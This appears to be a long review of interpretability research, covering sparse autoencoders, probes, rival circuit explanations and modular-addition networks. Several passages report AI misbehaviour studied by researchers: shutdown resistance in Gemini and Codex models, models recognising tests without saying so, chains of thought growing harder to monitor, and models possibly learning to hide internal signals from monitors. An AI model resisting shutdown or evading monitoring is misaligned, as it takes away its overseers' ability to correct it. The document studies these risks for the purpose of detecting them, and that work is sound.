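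One could object that these comparisons are unfair because the simpler methods are given a named concept and labelled examples, while the main attraction of SAEs is that they need neither. This is a good defence of SAEs as a way to find things that nobody was looking for. Google DeepMind's team accepts it, and mentions latents whose activity depends on whether a model knows facts about a person or thing. Steering with those latents can make the model invent an answer when it would otherwise have said it didn't know. But anyone who defends SAEs this way also concedes that once researchers know what they want to detect, they are usually better off collecting examples of it.

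### Results from 2026

Some later evidence is worse for SAEs. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew which features the SAEs should recover. Three of the four leading types of SAE they tested recovered only 7–9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance. This supports DeepMind's complaint about judging SAEs by reconstruction. Real activations may have a different structure, so the percentages may not apply to language models.

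Other tools have done better on practical tasks. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. During Anthropic's pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than the baselines and could succeed even without the model's training data.

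This is a success by the standard of usefulness, but it is less clear that the descriptions are correct. Training rewards them only for allowing a good reconstruction, not for being faithful or easy to understand. The essay *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that readers can't trace which part of an activation led to a description, and that the describing model can make things up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues corroborated their case studies with independent methods, which is reasonable for a handful of findings but would be difficult for everything a monitoring system reports.

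These results don't reverse the comparisons from 2025, but they suggest that the failures were specific to SAEs and not shared by every method that uses a model's internals. The linear probes that beat SAEs at detecting harmful requests also use the model's activations.

### The case for ambitious interpretability

Four days after DeepMind's post, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He thinks researchers should still try to understand networks fully, for two main reasons.

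Some hypotheses are hard to tell apart from a model's behaviour alone, especially if the model may be scheming. Gao compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each experiment provides little information, and the overall picture can mislead. A proper debugger lets a programmer see at once that several of their assumptions were wrong.

His other reason is that future AI may be very different from current models. If we know why a method works, we have a better chance of predicting which changes will break it.

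Gao also argues that ambitious work does get feedback, because researchers can measure how faithful a circuit is. He says that current methods all score zero on the strictest tests devised so far, which leaves plenty of room to improve. As evidence of progress, he compares the name-task circuit from 2022, which has 26 attention heads of 64 channels each, with his team's recent circuits. These explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also pass a slightly stricter test, in which the researchers set everything outside the circuit to its average over general training text, not just over similar sentences.

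However, Gao's team trained new models to have simple circuits, while the name-task circuit comes from an ordinary model. He acknowledges that this makes the comparison harder and guesses that researchers could extend the method to existing models. Until they do, the progress is mostly in building networks that are easier to understand.

A commenter on Gao's post doubted that full understanding is possible, because AI systems inherit more of the world's detail than a person can hold in their head. Even if a person only had to be able to answer any particular question, given plenty of time, they would still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that makes their answer wrong, which again requires knowing the whole network. If the answers only have to be more reliable than those of other methods, it is hard to see how the ambitious approach differs from the pragmatic one.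 The commenter still liked most of the research that Gao recommends, partly because it seems more likely to apply to very different AI systems.

Another commenter defended ambitious work by arguing that the alternatives are limited. If developers use a signal from inside a model to decide how to train it, training may favour models that hide the signal. A developer who understands why the signal appeared could correct the cause instead, and a deeper understanding might also be harder for a model to evade. This argument depends on researchers reaching that understanding in time, possibly with AI doing much of the research.

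Another objection, raised in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, is that great discoveries rarely begin with a plan for using them. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially if they had considered only projects likely to be useful within ten years. Google DeepMind's team grants that this might be right and agrees that part of the field should follow its curiosity. But they think too many researchers already do, so an additional researcher should probably work on something more practical. This judgement about how to divide the field's effort could be correct even if the most important discovery eventually comes from someone who ignored it.

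### When success on a proxy carries over

Suppose a lie detector works by checking whether a model writes "I should lie now" in its reasoning. It could get a perfect score on a test where every lying model writes something similar, but miss a model that deceives people strategically. Google DeepMind gives this example in its post, and warns that researchers who optimise too hard for a proxy may stop making progress towards the real goal. It advises them to look regularly for ways the two could diverge.

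Joshi and colleagues argue that this advice doesn't address a more basic problem. Success on a proxy task is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that predict success on the proxy but failure on the goal. "The detector recognises deception" and "the detector recognises confessions" both predict a perfect score on the test, so that score is no reason to prefer the first explanation. They want researchers to state what would have to be true for a result to carry over to the real goal, and then collect evidence that it is true. On their account, SAE probes failed on unfamiliar data because the training data didn't determine which latents should generalise.

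In DeepMind's investigation of shutdown resistance, clarifying the prompt stopped the resistance every time with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is good evidence that confusion was the cause in that model. But when the research organisation Palisade later tried the same change, some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted. DeepMind's researchers speculate that models specialised for coding may treat the shutdown script as another puzzle to solve. The explanation was useful for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its success there didn't show which other models it would fit.

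Joshi and colleagues can't remove this uncertainty either, but they replace the general question of whether a result will carry over with questions about specific assumptions, such as whether two concepts vary independently in the data. This is an improvement because researchers can test some of these assumptions and will know what to suspect if a method fails. They still have to find out whether the assumptions hold where people actually use the model, which no proof can establish. A guarantee isn't always necessary, though. The linear probes for harmful requests worked on new jailbreaks although nobody had shown that they tracked a unique concept. Asking for stronger assurances makes most sense where a failure would be serious and nobody would notice it until too late.

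### Is the search for mechanisms misguided?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a more sweeping criticism in their 2025 article *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They think years of effort have produced little insight into how AI systems behave because the approach wrongly assumes that complex systems reduce to simple mechanisms people can grasp. A terabyte-sized model, they argue, may be impossible to explain briefly enough for anyone to follow. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking individual molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend that interpretability researchers likewise work from the top down, starting with patterns across a network's activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

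Much of this is hard to dispute. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves call neural networks an example of the pitfalls of reductionism, because we know every weight and operation but still don't understand the system. They also warn that low-level explanations may not lead to higher-level ones. Physicists don't know in general whether they can derive the laws of thermodynamics from particle physics. Similarly, researchers might understand many small parts of a network without being able to answer the questions they care about.

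On the philosophers' account, the parts of a mechanism can be as large as the explanation requires. For example, we can explain the greenhouse effect without tracking individual molecules. Each part may have its own mechanism, which we can leave unexplained until we need it. If a model behaves badly because it represents the situation as a test and a later component responds to that representation, those two steps could be a mechanistic explanation even though each involves millions of weights.

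This reply answers the charge of reductionism, but it does not show that the search will succeed. A network might have no intermediate level at which a few parts produce most of its behaviour. Google DeepMind's team suspects that networks have some clear structure, which accounts for the main factors in their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. If so, researchers can explain a good deal mechanistically, but Hendrycks and Hiscott are probably right that complete explanations will be too long for anyone to follow.

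Their complaint that the field has little to show for its work is also too strong, at least for interpretability in general. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists discoveries that led to better AI systems. In 2013, for example, researchers built a record-setting image classifier by using a new method for attributing a network's decisions to parts of an image. The discovery of induction heads later helped others design better state space models, an alternative to transformers. Induction heads are a finding about mechanisms, and they were useful to people who weren't trying to explain anything. Better classifiers don't make AI safe, though, so someone who cares mainly about safety can reasonably ask for different examples.

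### The laboratories' positions in late 2026

By the end of 2026, two leading laboratories had publicly moved away from full reverse-engineering as their main goal. Google DeepMind announced this in a December 2025 post. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The Anthropic team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year it had shifted towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing what models do at several levels of abstraction. Its priorities are detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words, finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, and basic research on how models think and generalise.

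OpenAI's position is less clear. Gao wrote that his post was a personal opinion and didn't necessarily represent the views of the company's interpretability team. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or working with Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. This suggests that OpenAI is interested in the field, but it doesn't show which approach the company favours.

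The survey by Barez and colleagues treats pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six research orientations. The other four are studying how models develop during training, tracing the causes of behaviour over time, having models interpret themselves, and automating interpretability research.

Anthropic and DeepMind have both become more practical but emphasised different tools. In 2025, DeepMind's researchers recommended trying simple methods first, including reading a model's chain of thought, which they had found surprisingly powerful. Lindsey worries that reading the chain of thought is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey therefore thinks it is more urgent to develop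 monitors that read a model's activations directly.

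## Does a network have one correct description?

People who want different things from an explanation may reasonably prefer different ones, but the network itself may still have a single correct description that good explanations approximate. Many researchers write as if it does. Williams and colleagues quote one paper that describes the goal as finding "the ground truth network features" and another that hopes to carve neural networks "at their joints". They call this the assumption of a One True Decomposition and reject it.

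The answer affects how we should interpret differing results. Suppose a researcher runs the same method twice and gets two different sets of features. At least one run has failed if there is only one correct set, but both may have succeeded if there are several.

### The argument from a network's success

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think a network has one correct description. They call it the *ur-explanation*, meaning the idealised explanation of the network's behaviour in terms of the structures it learned. Following the philosopher Hilary Putnam, they argue that a very successful explanation of a network would be a miracle if it were badly wrong. They apply the same reasoning to the network itself. In their view, a trained network is like a theory because it condenses data and predicts new cases, so its success would be a miracle if its representations didn't roughly correspond to things in the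 world.

This is a reasonable argument that successful networks contain real structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add, in a single sentence of their summary, that there is only one correct account of that structure. The argument doesn't show this, because two different theories can be equally successful. For example, classical mechanics has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which posit different underlying entities but predict the same observations.

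A defender of uniqueness could reply that networks are much easier to study than planets. Researchers can read every activation exactly and change any of them, and each change has one definite result. If two explanations predict different results, at least one is wrong. But researchers can't use these experiments to choose between explanations that are too vague to predict results, or between two that predict the same result for every change.

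### Mechanisms inside mechanisms

Williams and colleagues base their case for pluralism on how biologists work. Parts of a mechanism can have mechanisms of their own, as when a neuron fires because ion channels open and close, and neither level is more real than the other. Similarly, in the name task, "this head copies names" and an account of how the head's weights do the copying can both be correct.

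They also make the stronger claim that understanding often requires several models that divide the network in different, overlapping ways. A decomposition that helps researchers control the network's outputs may not be the best for detecting deception. On this view, we should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, not by how closely it matches the network's one "real" structure.

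The nested levels give little support to the stronger claim. Someone who believes in a single correct description can accept that it has levels, just as an atlas can map both a country and its cities. Two descriptions at the *same* level that pass the same tests and still disagree would be harder to reconcile with that belief.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a network ever has only one explanation that passes the tests. They call such an explanation *identifiable*, a term from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data and the assumptions leave only one possible set of parameters. They trained networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation.

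Their main example computes XOR, which takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tried two strategies, which between them cover most of how the field works:

- *Where-then-what* starts by looking for a circuit. The researchers listed every subnetwork, ran each one on its own, and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose output matches the neuron's activations.
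- *What-then-where* starts with an algorithm, such as "check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1". The researchers searched for neurons that could hold the algorithm's intermediate results, and kept the alignments with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%.

The first strategy found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in total. The second tested only two algorithms but found 159 perfect alignments, including some for each algorithm.

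The number of explanations grows quickly with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which they found no explanation. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. The circuit figures are undercounts because they tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

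Changes to the training had mixed effects on the number of explanations. Training to a very low loss modestly reduced the number of algorithms that fit. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. Training one network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though only up to four gates. A network that computes more gates probably has less spare capacity for alternative explanations to fit.

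Large language models perform many tasks, so they may be less ambiguous than a network that computes only XOR. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to these models, but say that anyone who expects the ambiguity to disappear needs to show why. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network they trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s.

### How much the rival explanations disagree

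Méloux and colleagues call two explanations *incompatible* if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. This excludes explanations that can coexist because they answer different questions or describe different levels. Incompatible explanations describe the same behaviour of the same network, but imply different causal routes from the inputs to the output.

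The definition is sensible, but the totals make the disagreement look larger than it is. The researchers tried 56 formulas on a second XOR network, which the paper describes in more detail. Only four had perfect alignments, so the causal test ruled out most of them. Two of the four are "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)". These are logically the same, and their alignments use the same neurons. They differ only in whether high activation in a neuron means, say, "both" or "not both". The remaining two formulas check "at least one" twice. None of the four checks for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", which is the other obvious method.

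The where-then-what strategy was less selective. It found 59 perfect circuits in this second network, with 114,230 interpretations. The paper lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit, and the first two differ only in the final gate. Call the values of the two neurons that feed this gate $P$ and $Q$. According to one interpretation, the gate computes "not $P$", and according to the other, it computes "$Q$ and not $P$":

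| Inputs to the network | $P$ | $Q$ | Not $P$ | $Q$ and not $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly one is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (No input produces this) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two interpretations agree on every input and disagree only about a combination of values that no input produces. The disagreement is still real, because a researcher could force both neurons to 0 and look at the output, but the consistency test doesn't require this.

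Other interpretations come from changing the cutoff between activations read as 0 and those read as 1. The neuron that holds $Q$ represents "not both" if the cutoff is 0.777 and "exactly one" if it is 0.987. Its activation carries both pieces of information, so we would have to find out which one the output neuron uses.

Similarly, two circuits can each compute XOR alone without contradiction, unless someone calls one of them *the* circuit. Méloux and colleagues point out that papers often use this phrase. For example, Wang and colleagues wrote that they had discovered "the circuit" for the name task.

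The experiments show that the field's usual tests don't single out one explanation, but they don't rule out a test that could. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one either, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They are more hopeful about requiring an explanation to account for the whole network and to justify causally whatever it leaves out. They also suggest checking each explanation against several criteria at once. Any such test would also have to limit how researchers match variables to activations, because Sutter and colleagues proved that unrestricted maps can fit almost any algorithm.

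### Sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds

Nobody can list every explanation of a large language model, but researchers can check whether an SAE finds the same latents each time they train it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed, which determines the starting weights. They paired up the latents of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, once by comparing the weights that detect each latent and once by comparing the directions each latent adds to the reconstruction. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

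SAEs trained with different random seeds shared 42% of their latents when they had about 32,000 latents and were trained on Pythia 160M, but only 30% when they had 131,000 latents and were trained on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of an average SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight SAEs.

The unmatched latents tended to be harder to interpret, but some were clear. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it was active, yet the latent paired with it in the other SAE was very different. One training run can therefore produce interpretable latents that another does not.

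The overlap depends heavily on the method. It fell as the dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs were more consistent than top-k ones, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found over 90% of latents were shared. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up activations, not a list of the features a model truly uses. This is the right way to treat today's SAEs, but they also attribute the differences to the loss function's many local optima, where training can get stuck. If so, the results may be better evidence about how SAE training works than about whether a unique set of features exists.

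### The search for basic units

The description also depends on how many latents the SAE has. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64 (a way of writing data as text) that split into three in a larger SAE, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. In a related problem, *absorption*, a specific latent replaces a general one on some inputs. For example, a latent for words that start with L may stay inactive on "lion" because "lion" has its own latent. The label "starts with L" would then be wrong for some words.

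*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) challenges the idea that a large enough dictionary would find a network's basic units, which it defines as unique, complete and atomic (indivisible). The researchers tested for completeness by inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and was now counting it twice. They found both kinds of latent. For instance, an SAE on GPT-2 with 1,536 latents had 657 with no close match in an SAE with 768, including one for the phrase "make sure".

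To test whether an SAE's latents could be broken down further, they trained a second SAE on the directions of the first one's 49,152 latents. The second SAE described each direction with an average of four entries from a dictionary of 2,304. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's entries, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

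Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size is right for every purpose. Small SAEs miss information, while large ones combine simpler latents because this increases sparsity, as with the earlier "red cube" latent. The evidence that small SAEs are incomplete is strong, but the evidence that latents in large ones can be split into simpler units is weaker, partly because the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Also, even if the network treats Einstein as a single unit, the direction for Einstein may resemble the one for scientists because the two concepts have a lot in common. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether basic units exist.

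### New evidence for atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the strongest recent case for basic units. They assume that each activation vector is a sum of at most $K$ feature directions from a much longer list, and that the directions are distinct enough for the vector to determine the strength of each feature. They also assume that every combination of $K$ features occurs, with enough variety in their strengths. They prove that the list is then unique in the sense that no other list can describe all the vectors exactly with fewer than $K$ features each, and any shorter list needs at least $2K$ features for some inputs.

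The proof doesn't show that real networks meet these assumptions, so Peng and colleagues derived predictions to test. If the theory is right, an SAE that is too small should still find the most common features, and larger SAEs should keep them. A general feature that disappears through splitting should come back once the SAE is large enough.

They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. When they trained SAEs on different datasets, between 26% and 59% of the directions matched. As predicted, one model's latent for words that start with "a" got worse as the SAE grew and then recovered. This dip disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use more latents at once, so splitting may largely result from forcing SAEs to be too sparse.

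These results are evidence against the view that features simply get finer as dictionaries grow, but they do not establish that networks have one true set of features. About 30% of the directions in the smaller SAEs did not persist, and the most common patterns in a dataset might be easy to find again even if there were no complete list of atoms. The assumption that every combination of features occurs seems unrealistic for language, where many concepts never appear together. If one feature is always present whenever another is, the theory still determines which inputs they are active on, but not their directions. Peng and colleagues also have not tested the theory on models that generate text. Even a unique description of activations may not be the one that later layers use, for the reason Bushnaq and colleagues gave.

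### Consistency and identifiability theorems

Another response to unstable SAEs is to build more stable ones. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should routinely measure how similar the dictionaries from separate runs are. With suitable design choices, they reached an average correlation of 0.80 between dictionaries from top-k SAEs trained on language model activations. This figure is an average similarity, while Paulo and Belrose's 42% is the share of latents above a threshold, so the two results don't contradict each other.

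Consistency matters because researchers can hardly build on a feature that disappears when they rerun the training. But a method can be consistent and still wrong. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, gives the same answer every time on the same data. But when Peng and colleagues ran it on different datasets, a median of only 1% of the directions matched, because each set of directions accurately described its own dataset.

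To rule out other descriptions, we would need a proof that a method recovers the right variables. Joshi and colleagues explain why a low reconstruction error isn't enough. Suppose one latent stands for speech and another for music. We could blend the two and have the decoder undo the blending, and the reconstruction would be exactly the same. A sparsity penalty rules out many such blends, but several sparse dictionaries may still score about equally well.

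Researchers in *causal representation learning* study which extra assumptions would single out one description. They typically assume that some real variables, such as sentiment and topic, generated the data, and prove that a method recovers these variables, though possibly in a different order or on a different scale. The proofs usually require data from several interventions on the variables. *Sparse shift autoencoders*, for example, learn from pairs of samples that differ in an unknown number of concepts. The method provably recovers the concepts that changed if the pairs are varied enough, but it can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together.

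With such a theorem, researchers know what to check. But the theorem is about the variables that generated the data, and a network might not use the same ones.

Joshi and colleagues ask only that the evidence narrow the possibilities to an *equivalence class*, a set of descriptions that fit the evidence equally well. They suggest that how small the class must be depends on the task. For sorting inputs into two groups, any description that lets a flat boundary separate the groups is enough. Steering may require only the right subspace for a concept, while editing a particular piece of knowledge requires the individual variables. This is a sensible compromise because it drops the demand for one description without accepting every description that someone finds useful.

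### Equivalent interpretations

Sun and Toneva also work with classes of explanations. Méloux and colleagues had shown that one network can fit many explanations, and one explanation can also fit many networks. Sun and Toneva infer that comparing individual circuits makes little sense. They propose treating two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other, so their method, described earlier, compares a network with whole families of variants.

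Whether two explanations are equivalent depends on the level of detail. The least detailed explanation is a single box labelled "solves the task", which every network that solves the task implements. The most detailed is the network itself, which only that exact network implements. Sun and Toneva argue that a definition of equivalence that ignored the level of detail would fail. So pluralists are right at least that we must choose a level before we can ask whether two networks work the same way.

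Sun and Toneva also used the method to compare tasks, scoring how similar GPT-2's next-token prediction is to the way it identifies parts of speech. The score was 0.48 across all tokens, about the same for articles and prepositions, and significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation. This makes sense if predicting such punctuation depends mostly on grammar. But the score doesn't identify the shared procedure or show which of several explanations is correct for either task.

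### Differences of level and real conflicts

A useful test of whether two descriptions conflict is to look for an intervention whose results they predict differently. "This head copies names" and an account of the weights that do the copying make no conflicting predictions, so they differ only in level of description. Descriptions that swap the labels "both" and "not both" also make no conflicting predictions.

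Claims about where a network stores something can contradict each other. Suppose one explanation places "at least one input is 1" only in the first neuron, and another places it only in the third. If changing the third neuron changes the output in the way the second explanation predicts, the first explanation is at best incomplete.

Feature splitting can be either kind of disagreement. One latent for base64 and three latents for its parts can both be accurate, just as "animal" and "dog" can both describe a picture. The two descriptions conflict only if one researcher claims that the next layer uses the general category and another claims that it uses the three parts separately. Researchers could test this by changing a letter signal into a digit signal and checking whether the later layers respond differently.

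Much of the disagreement between SAEs trained with different random seeds may come from omissions. If one SAE has a latent for country names in court citations and another doesn't, the second is missing something, but that doesn't imply the first is wrong. These omissions become a serious problem when someone treats either dictionary as a complete list of the network's features.

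## How much must an explanation cover?

An explanation can be right about every part it mentions and still leave out something important. The best evidence on how much such gaps matter comes from small networks, where researchers have revised accepted explanations.

### Addition on a clock face

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, meaning that the count returns to 0 after 112. They wrote that they "fully reverse engineer" its algorithm. On an ordinary clock, where 10 + 3 = 1, the algorithm works like this:

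1. Represent each number by the cosine and sine of its angle on a circle. The clock has 30° steps, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°.
2. Combine these with identities such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$ to get the cosine and sine of the total angle. This is 390°, which is the same as 30°.
3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the total. The number 1 is at 30°, so it gets the highest possible score.

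With one circle, the wrong answers 12 and 2 score almost as high as 1. The network therefore uses several circles with different step sizes and adds up the scores. Here is the example again with a second circle, whose steps are 150°:

| Answer | 30° steps | 150° steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
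| 7 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The best wrong answer now gets half the score of the right one, instead of 87%.

Nanda and colleagues' network used five circles, each with its own frequency. A formula based on these five frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the logits. Removing any one of them from the logits made the predictions much worse, while removing everything except these five reduced the loss by 70%.

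But their account doesn't explain how the network carries out the second step. The identities require multiplication, whereas a neuron in this MLP only takes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces negative results with zero. Nanda and colleagues confirmed the products by running every input, without showing how the neurons produced them.

### The pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that some networks seemed to add numbers using a different algorithm from the one Nanda and colleagues found. They named the earlier algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

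The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. For 12 and 1, the midpoint lies in the direction of 15°. For 10 and 3, it lies in the same direction but much closer to the centre. Every pair that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on this line, at either 15° or 195°, and doubling either angle gives 30°, the position of 1.

This method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. The two algorithms therefore predict different logits for a possible answer $c$:

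$$\text{clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),$$

where $w$ is the size of one step. The extra factor is 0.97 for 12 + 1, 0.26 for 10 + 3 and zero for 1 + 7.

Zhong and colleagues tested a network with constant attention, which can't use its attention to multiply. When they kept one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's logits, and the clock formula explained about 75%. But they confirmed the angle-doubling step by running every input, so the MLP remained unexplained.

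### How neurons double an angle

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained this step for constant-attention networks. Each neuron responds most strongly to midpoints in one direction, at an angle $\phi$, and its effect on the logits follows a wave shifted by $2\phi$. The neurons' angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up their contributions approximates an integral:

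$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each neuron acts like one thin rectangle under a curve, and the rectangles' total area is the score the network needs.

In the network they studied most closely, the sum differed from the integral by 3–5%. The smallest upper bound they could prove on this error without running every input was much larger, at 48–70%. They attribute the difference to not fully understanding how errors from neighbouring rectangles cancel. They also trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output, as the explanation requires.

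Zhong and colleagues had noticed weaker circles with twice the frequency of the main ones, but concluded that these played little part in the predictions. Yip and colleagues found that they do matter. In their main network, the pizza formula explained 86% of the variance in the logits, while the clock formula, which was supposed to be wrong for this network, explained 98%. The weaker circles accounted for the discrepancy. They add most to the right answer when the two numbers are nearly opposite, which is where the pizza algorithm fails.

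It is therefore risky to dismiss the unexplained part of a network just because it is small. Nanda and colleagues had a better reason to ignore the unexplained part of their network's logits, because removing it improved the predictions.

### Whether the clock and the pizza are different

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later questioned whether there were two algorithms. They examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of each. If a network used the clock algorithm, the inputs to its neurons for one frequency should form a circle. In both networks they filled a disc, as expected with the pizza algorithm. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, those with ordinary attention and those with constant attention were almost indistinguishable on this measure.

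The researchers conclude that the clock doesn't occur naturally in practice. Their theorem rules it out only if each neuron adds one wave for each input number and the two waves have similarly distributed shifts, but their experiments suggest that both conditions usually hold. Zhong and colleagues observed that the two example networks have different patterns of logits, which still needs an explanation. Both networks may use midpoints but correct for the weak cases to different degrees. Yip and colleagues showed that such corrections can make pizza logits look like clock logits.

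*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general description that covers both algorithms. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder leaves several possibilities, but only 10 fits both. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use an approximate version of this method, in which each frequency favours a set of answers and only the right answer is in every set.

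This description covers more networks than the earlier ones but gives less detail about each. It doesn't specify how a network computes the sets, so it can't replace Yip and colleagues' account of the MLP. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a paper on modular multiplication, still repeats the original claim of completeness, describing Nanda and colleagues as having "fully reverse-engineered" the addition algorithm.

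### Combining two shuffles

A second series of revisions concerns networks that combine shuffles of five cards. There are 120 possible shuffles, and doing one after another always has the same effect as some single shuffle. The network receives two shuffles and has to output the single shuffle equivalent to doing both in order.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued that the network turns each shuffle into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the result with the matrix for each possible answer. The clock algorithm is a special case where the matrices are rotations of a circle. Two directions predicted by this theory explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and removing the rest didn't affect the loss.

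Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same setup and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that almost every neuron's inputs took only a few distinct values, which sorted the shuffles into sets called cosets. One such set contains every shuffle that moves the bottom card to the top. Here is how a neuron can help detect whether the combined shuffle does this:

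| Place in the pack | Input if the first shuffle moves the bottom card here | Input if the second shuffle moves the card here to the top |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (top) | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 (bottom) | 4 | −4 |

Suppose the first shuffle moves the bottom card to place 4 and the second moves the card in place 4 to the top. The inputs are 2 and −2, which cancel, so the neuron stays inactive. If the second shuffle instead takes the card from place 2, the inputs add up to 4 and the neuron becomes active, which is evidence against any answer that puts the bottom card on top. A second neuron with the signs reversed is active when the sum is negative. The network can identify the combined shuffle from many such signals about which card ends up where.

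Stander and colleagues tested the properties of this circuit with causal experiments. Both papers therefore had substantial evidence, and both claimed a complete account. Stander and colleagues concluded that it is very hard to be confident about an interpretation, even in such a simple setting.

### What a proof added

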